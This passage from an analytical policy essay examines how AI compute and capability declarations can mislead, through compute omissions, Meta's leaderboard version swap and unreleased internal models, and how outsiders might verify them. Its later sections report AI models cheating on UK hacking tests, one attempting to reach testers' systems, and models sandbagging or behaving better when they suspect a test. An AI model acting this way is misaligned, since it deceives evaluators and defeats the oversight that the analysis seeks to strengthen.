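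| EU AI Act | Training compute, technical documentation, evaluations and serious incidents | Within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that the model will | The Commission, with some information for business customers and the public | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments and incidents | At release; about every three months for internal use; 15 days for most incidents | The public and the state emergency office | No compulsory audit |
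| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours for incidents | The public and a new state office | Oversight by the new office |
| Anthropic's measurements (voluntary) | AI-led research, oversight of agents and use of compute | No legal deadline | The public | Outside evaluators, at the company's invitation |
| Pachocki's proposal (not adopted) | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Before a developer crosses each limit | Not settled | Not settled |

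## In what ways can an AI declaration be false?

An AI declaration can be wrong because the developer left some computing out of the total, because it tested a different model from the one it released, or because the model behaved differently during testing. An accurate declaration can still mislead if the reported quantity no longer tracks what models can do. Legal reporting duties are so new that most of the evidence comes from voluntary disclosures, a public leaderboard and government tests.

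### Leaving compute out of the count

A developer can lower the compute it declares by choosing what to count, much as Britain could leave protective water out of a battleship's standard displacement. The earlier model, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer uses another 20 per cent on reinforcement learning, or on synthetic data (training text that an AI model writes), the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

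Having a large model write even a fairly small share of the training text can take up that extra 20 per cent. Of the six operations per parameter per token used in training, about two run the text through the model and four work out how to adjust the model. Writing text takes only the first two. With the extra 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a model the same size as the one being trained could write about 9 trillion tokens, but a model ten times as large could write only 900 billion, or 6 per cent of the original 15 trillion.

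Besides synthetic data, the European Commission's guidelines count "other capability-enhancing activities" that contribute directly to updating the parameters, according to PPC Land. On any natural reading, that includes reinforcement learning. A developer that left it out and declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations would omit 17 per cent of the real figure, about the same share as Germany omitted when it declared Bismarck's weight.

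Developers could still dispute how much computing counts. A developer might generate ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, train on only two trillion, and then claim that only a fifth of the computing used to generate the text contributed to the model. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company could therefore defend a narrow count in court, much as the American navy defended its reading of the rebuilding clause for Lexington and Saratoga.

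The missing 17 per cent is also within the 30 per cent error the guidelines allow, so an official would need the figure for each stage of training to notice the omission.

Mistakes can also make the figure too high. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, for each token. If the model in the example had 100 billion active parameters but 800 billion in total, an engineer who used the total in the formula by mistake would get 7.2 × 10²⁵, eight times the correct figure.

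### Models that need less compute than expected

A correct compute figure can still give the wrong impression of a model. Similarly, battleship tonnage became a poorer guide to naval strength once aircraft could sink battleships.

When Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations to train, LessWrong user backslashN called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The user added that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. So Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by counting only pretraining.

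A reply to the post shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure Nesov revised the inputs:

| | Active parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
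| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but the result fell by a factor of four. The number of parameters affects the result twice, because a larger model is also trained on more text. Nesov relied partly on the cost of running the models, which depends on how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips, and outsiders have to guess that too.

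The disclosure covers "most" Claude models and does not name them. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In that case the threshold would apply to Anthropic's most powerful models but miss some that were the best of their time.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives Kaplan's explanation: better training methods have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a training run's total compute now indicates a model's ability much less well than its pretraining loss does. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ operations on any one model. The developer would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a count of the operations used on one model leaves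 out the experiments that taught the developer how to train it, because those experiments updated other models.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate. Since June 2026 it has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, and the disclosure supports that request. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models. This makes the figure somewhat more believable, since a company trying to escape regulation would have had good reason not to disclose it.

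### Equal loss, different ability

Pretraining loss follows ability more closely than compute does, but it misses whatever a model learns afterwards. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
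| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Values in the loss column are comparable only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

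Mowshowitz noticed the same gap over a longer period. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress in those years came after pretraining.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much. Some of the apparent change in loss could come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledged testing the models on a fairly small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

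The capability index has problems of its own. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that it assumes a fixed relation between a model's ability *C*, a test's difficulty *D* and the model's score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the test's difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so the index places models with those scores three units apart. Other curves fit the test results about as well and would give different distances. Lewis concludes that such scores can usually show which model is better, but not by how much.

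Kaplan's argument still holds despite this criticism because it depends mainly on the order of the models. The 22-unit gap between o3 and GPT-4o can't be taken as an exact measure of how much better o3 is, but o3 does better across a wide range of tests, and the loss figures don't show this.

### Why a limit on loss could be gamed

Under the loss limits that Pachocki proposed, a developer would want its loss to look higher than it was, just as a navy wanted its ships to look lighter than they were.

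A developer would lose little by reporting a false pretraining loss, because customers pay for a model that writes good code or answers questions well and never see its loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that developers could make technical choices that raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. They might do this without intending to cheat, since a limit based on loss gives engineers choosing between two reasonable methods a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss. But a developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about test results, and auditors could catch that lie more easily than an inflated loss figure.

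*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example of how loss can misrepresent a model's capability. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would give a probability of zero to any correct token containing a Z, and because the formula for loss takes the logarithm of that probability, its average loss would be infinite. Any auditor would notice this, but subtler versions would be harder to spot. If a developer had begun training models to do something other than predict the next token, for example, it might be unclear whether the developer was gaming the measure.

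Kaplan also objects that a loss limit would change what developers build. If they could not improve pretraining, they might train smaller, cheaper models with much more intense reinforcement learning. They could also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply. The naval limits had a similar effect in Japan, where designers met their tonnage totals by saving weight in ways the treaties did not measure, and one of the resulting torpedo boats capsized.

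Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so a mistake in the scoring can teach it to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and Kaplan links some recent incidents of bad behaviour to faulty ones. He also published results from an automated audit of four models that went through this stage together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

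| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which suggests that limiting pretraining might be counterproductive. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it was being cautious while observed.

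One argument on OpenAI's side is that a model with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out the reasoning that human or automated monitors read. OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models could do without written reasoning grew as loss fell, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts this evidence but expects stronger pretraining to produce better monitors too. He sees a greater risk in limiting pretraining alone while reinforcement learning continues freely.

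Lorica mentions another difficulty from the same article, that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete and open to gaming, and they think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party ran it, and they expect people to notice the worst gaming and the industry to improve the rules. Their view doesn't really contradict Kaplan's, since both want several measures instead of one.

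### Testing one version and releasing another

Japan's Mogami-class cruisers carried 6.1-inch guns while the treaty limited them, but Japan later replaced these with 8-inch guns. Even an accurate inspection in 1936 would therefore have been a poor guide to the guns they carried in the war. An AI developer can change its model between testing and release much faster than a dockyard could replace a cruiser's guns.

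The best-known dispute of this kind involved LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) describes the ranking as influential enough to affect billions of dollars of investment.

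In April 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a model called Llama 4 Maverick that had apparently reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the public model lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard. Meta had submitted a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the fine print described this as a chat version "optimized for conversationality".

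LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also changed its rules.

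The version Meta actually released ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when LMArena tested it, and most of those models had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that ranks the released version 32nd.

Whether Meta made a false statement is debatable. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not tell readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download, and most people drew the wrong conclusion from the ranking even though the label was true. The American navy also disclosed only part of the truth with its asterisk beside the 33,000-ton figure for Lexington and Saratoga.

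### The best of 27 attempts

Three weeks later, a larger study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), suggested that the Llama 4 dispute was part of a wider practice. It combined data on two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also used a sample of contests collected from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names.

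"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena in the weeks before the release of Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. Counting a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. LMArena did not require developers to publish every result, so a favoured developer could try many versions, keep the highest score and withdraw the rest. Academic laboratories did not appear to test any privately.

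Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. If *s* is one version's measured score, then on average

max(s₁, s₂, … , sₙ) > s.

The researchers demonstrated this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the margins of error of about 20 points, and on the usual scale for such scores it corresponds to winning only about 52 per cent of contests. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places by chance.

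They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them.

The size of the advantage from many attempts is less certain. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation. As a rough lower bound, if the margins of 20 points are ordinary 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Any larger gain must come from real differences between the versions.

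Selecting a version that really is better is ordinary product development. If the developer releases that version, its score is exaggerated only by the part due to luck. The score is much more misleading if the developer releases a different version, or if voters on the site like things that other users don't need. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its success on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

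The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and that they began the study after suspecting that the site was showing their model too rarely. Their interest is a reason for caution about their account of the site's motives, but it does not affect the experiment with identical copies, which anyone allowed to submit two models could repeat.

A leaderboard ranking is not a legal declaration, but developers also choose the results that go into a system card or risk report, so the same problem could arise there. Even a careful comparison can depend on the testing conditions. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 to 176.4) might therefore be partly due to this difference.

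### Models that never leave the company

A developer can accurately declare every model it sells and still leave out its strongest one. Germany hid its submarine parts in much the same way, keeping them in a Kiel warehouse until 1935, so there was no complete submarine for anyone to count.

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 included three models that it had not released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
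|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model was the most capable that Anthropic was using internally. It scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between the earlier releases Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also had a stronger model in reserve, which had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

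A company can benefit from using such a model in its own research long before any customer does. The most worrying use, speeding up the development of stronger AI, requires no release. Yet the EU's AI Act covers only models that a developer places on the European market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A developer planning to sell a model may have to notify the Commission while still training it, but one that keeps the model for its own researchers may not have to tell the Commission anything. California requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but not a capability score.

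Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish these figures, so neither was hiding the models by December. But outsiders learned of Anthropic's August model about four months late, and only because the company decided to tell them.

### Models that cheat on tests

Some errors in AI declarations come from the model itself. A model can inflate its score by cheating. It can also score below its true ability, which is called sandbagging, or behave better than usual in response to signs that it is being tested.

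Cheating by AI models on tests is well documented. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined how leading models behaved in tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, a model usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. None of the models kept entirely to the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

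In the most extreme case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's testing systems by writing a program and running it on an outside service on the open internet. This set off a security alert. According to AISI, the attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

Testers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the models about it. When AISI questioned models about their conduct, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented forbidden actions as allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually rejected unauthorised actions when asked about them but still carried some out. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. AISI used another AI model to search for cheating and compared its findings with cases that people had identified. Because that model could miss some cases, AISI treats its counts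 as a minimum.

If a model cheats on a hacking test and nobody notices, its developer will report that the model is better at hacking than it is. This errs on the side of caution, but a test that a model can pass by cheating no longer measures hacking skill, so the developer may draw the wrong conclusion about which safeguards it needs.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, would be more dangerous. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half the tasks in a test of biological skills. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the tasks, but deliberately fails a fifth of those, will score 48 per cent, and the developer would sincerely declare that it was below the threshold. A developer could also arrange a low score itself, as it might under a limit on loss, but then somebody at the company would know the declaration was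 false.

### Models that suspect a test

To adjust its behaviour for a test, a model has to suspect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become very common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something its developer would not want.

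This figure leaves testers with very few cases in which the model raised no such suspicion. In 1,000 trials there would be about 40. If the model misbehaved once in every 50 unsuspecting trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all in those 40 would be

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The testers would miss the problem nearly half the time, even after running 1,000 trials. They also cannot be sure that the model was unsuspecting in all 40, because it might have suspected something without writing it down.

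The 96 per cent is not a rate of sandbagging, because a model may suspect that it is being tested, decide that this makes no difference and behave as it would elsewhere. Tests often feel artificial, so the suspicion is often reasonable. If the same model suspects a test almost as often during ordinary work, its behaviour in the tests may be fairly typical.

The measured rate of test awareness depends on how testers count, too. In some evaluations, an automated tester can rewind a conversation after the model's output includes a remark that the situation looks like a test, and try a different approach. If no such remark appears the second time, the testers could count the trial as one with or without test awareness, so two honest laboratories could publish quite different rates for the same model.

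Awareness still weakens the evidence from good results, such as Fable 5.2's low misalignment score, and the problem is growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that help people catch an AI system misbehaving. They found that many were weakening in the latest models, some faster than they had expected.

Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers came out heavier than their designers had planned, so the navy may for a while have been wrong about their weight in good faith. One careful weighing would have corrected the mistake, because a cruiser weighs the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a developer can run every required evaluation, report every result and still sign a false declaration. Running the same evaluation again may only repeat the error.

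## Could outsiders detect a false AI declaration?

Outsiders can use public information to estimate roughly how much computing an AI developer could do in a year, but not how much of it went into one model. To check a declaration properly, they need access to the developer's records, chips or staff. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators such access, and the evaluators have criticised one of its public reports as an understatement. Rival states would want stronger proof. In 2025, researchers set out how to provide it, but much of the equipment needed did not exist.

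### Adding up the chips

The closest AI equivalent of the naval constructor's displacement check is the hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they run and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve). The developer in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than twelve times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

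Suppose the developer gives an inspector a list meant to cover everything the chips did that year, and the items add up to 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations. If utilisation was 40 per cent, the list is complete. If it was 46 per cent, the chips performed 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations and the list leaves out about 1.9 × 10²⁵, enough to train nearly two more models at the EU threshold.

To rule out even one such model, the inspector would have to know the utilisation to within about three percentage points. Utilisation varies with the model's design and with how well engineers divide the work among the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating it among the unsolved research problems. The inspector could assume 100 per cent to be safe, but then an honest developer would appear to be hiding more than half its computing.

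A naval constructor who misjudged a hull's shape could miss a few thousand tons of one battleship, but an AI inspector can miss whole training runs. This is because the inspector's error applies to every chip the developer owns, while the threshold applies to a single model. With 100,000 chips, the same six-point error would hide 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice California's threshold.

Even an exact total would not show how the chips were used. Developers use them to train models, serve customers and run experiments, so a developer could understate the size of one training run and add the difference to another item in its declaration.

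### Satellites and electricity

An outsider without any list has to estimate the number of chips too. Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and its electricity use limits how many chips can be running:

chips ≤ power supplied ÷ power needed per chip.

For example, a site that draws 14 megawatts could run 10,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If the analyst knows only that each chip needs between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the site could have anywhere from 8,750 to about 11,700 chips. If utilisation could be anywhere from 35 to 45 per cent, the estimate for a year's computing runs from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.66 × 10²⁶ operations. That gap is nearly seven times the EU threshold.

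These methods are better for finding large undeclared data centres than for checking what declared ones are used for. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks. They also point out that developers could spread their chips over several sites, and that an observer can know where a data centre is without knowing much about how its owner uses it.

Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute were often too high, according to 机器之心. An analyst who relied on them might have accused an honest developer of understating its compute.

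### Auditing the logs

A developer's own computers record which jobs ran on which chips, so an auditor with access to those records need not infer everything from electricity bills. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using them to check promises to slow down AI research. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, who started it, and the model or data involved.
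2. It converts the hours into a common unit, separates work that makes models more capable from everything else, and estimates how much time the chips stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 projects picked at random from those it says do not improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Random picks can expose quite small deceptions if the auditor repeats them often enough. Let *h* be the share of the supposedly harmless computing that is really capabilities work. If larger projects are proportionately more likely to come up, the chance that *n* picks include some of it is

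1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If *h* is 1 per cent, 30 picks have only a 26 per cent chance of including any of the disguised work. A year of fortnightly reports gives 780 picks, which raises the chance above 99.9 per cent. But the auditor has to recognise the work from its description, and a job missing from the log cannot be picked.

Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme would be too weak for a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about research mislabelled as something else and about computing done outside the company. A company could also hide computing in time it reports as idle. In their example, 7 per cent of the company's computing capacity is idle. For the developer with 10,000 chips, that would be 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations a year, almost enough for a threshold-size run.

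By one estimate, extra safeguards could cut the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat, though this figure does not come from a trial. For 10,000 chips, a 6 per cent error is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would be just large enough to detect. For 100,000 chips, the same percentage error could hide seven such runs.

### Six layers of verification

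An auditor whom a company has agreed to admit can usually expect some cooperation. A government checking a rival cannot, so it would have to confirm four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
- That work followed the rules, for example because the model passed the required tests.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There were no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

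Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, drew up this list and warn that the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of the first three kinds but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, anyone who wants to cheat would sensibly choose to build one.

They describe six separate "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points:

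| Layer | What it could confirm | Main weakness | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, model and data the chips used | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing | Thoroughly vetted designs in leading chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Taps, and a reliable way to analyse the traffic |
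| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Small jobs disappear in the margin of error | Good estimates of utilisation, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Little new technology |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Little new technology |
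| National intelligence | Any violation that spies or intercepted messages reveal | Others may be unable to check the evidence | Little new technology |

The chip layer relies on a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key that the owner cannot read. A second feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector test a model without seeing it:

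1. The developer and the inspector examine the testing program and agree on it.
2. The developer supplies the model and the inspector supplies the test, both encrypted.
3. The chip runs the agreed program and releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".
4. A digital signature shows that the result came from that program.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on private computing. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions, which would matter much more between hostile states than in a friendly pilot.

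Checking a declaration with sensors requires a different procedure. The developer saves copies of the model during training. The inspector picks two of them and repeats the training between them on a separate, trusted group of chips. If this produces the second copy as declared, that stretch of training was probably genuine. Power readings then show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity the chips used. This check would be much stronger than an estimate from outside the building, but inspectors would still need to know the chips' utilisation, and researchers still need ways to spot training code written to fool the repeat run.

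None of the three hardware layers was ready in 2025. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected that cheats could get round the hardware until much more research was done. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

The layers could show that a developer ran an evaluation on the right model and reported the score correctly, but not that the evaluation was any good or that the model behaved normally if it recognised the test.

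### Searching for hidden chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much checking a strict limit would require. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have covered even the open model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

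A coalition led by the United States and China would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

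The formula at the start of this section implies that 16 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. The chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could therefore do some of the training that requires approval, but hardly any that the agreement bans.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would draw only 1.4 megawatts, so inspectors might not detect it from electricity records alone. If a treaty set a lower limit, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

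At the monitored sites, inspectors would need to tell whether chips were running existing models, which the agreement would mostly allow, or training new ones. Until the coalition developed tamper-resistant chip features for this, inspectors would need constant physical access. The agreement would also ban some research into better training methods. Chips provide little evidence of such research, so the coalition would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

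### METR inside Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic between August and October 2026, the most thorough outside check so far, was much more modest. Besides the staff interviews, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measurements from each stage of training, training compute figures and forecasts for a future model.

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR was therefore like a naval inspector who could read the builder's weight records and question the designers but did not put the ship in dry dock.

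METR still learned things from the records that it could not have learned from outside. It estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Chan and Huamani, METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released models could have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The scores of the unreleased models made that much less plausible.

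METR also compared a public declaration with its private version. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private report that it could plausibly have passed two overall, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

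The public sentence was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower. But readers did not learn how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which nobody who had read only the public version could have found out.

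Outside reviewers can also find a declaration poorly supported without proving it wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too crude to show much about the overall risk. METR also noted that the report drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

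Publication was the weak part of the autumn assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

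Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot repeat the analysis. This matters more than it would for a ship's weight, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it, so a second team might have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could at least give legislators the full evidence.

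METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that chooses its evaluators and can refuse their requests has some power over them, even if it never uses that power. METR's criticism of the August report is a good sign that it was willing to annoy its host. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive the kind of access an employee has, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

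### Why developers resist inspection

Anthropic's redactions are an example of a wider problem in arms control. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe the problem as a trade-off. An inspected state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but the same information "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that its rival could exploit in an arms race or a war.

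A simple way to express this is to let *a* be the least access that would convince the inspector and *s* the most that the inspected side could safely give. They can agree only if

a ≤ s.

If *a* is larger than *s*, two states may fail to agree on inspections even if both intend to comply, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. Inspecting a battleship in dry dock would have revealed its weight, but also its protection against torpedoes.

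The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because someone with full access to a model could copy it, whereas a foreign officer who inspected a battleship could not take it away. Training methods are nearly as sensitive, because a rival that learned them could build a better model with the chips it already had. Details of who owns which chips are less dangerous to share. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker choose targets.

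One way to make agreement easier is to increase *s* by giving inspectors an answer without the information behind it. Confidential Computing is meant to do this by releasing only a pass or a fail. Another way is to reduce *a* by inspecting less. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested this for military machines such as drones. To find out whether AI could fire a drone's weapons, inspectors would examine only the weapons system and trace where its commands came from. They would assume that the rest of the drone contained AI, without inspecting it.

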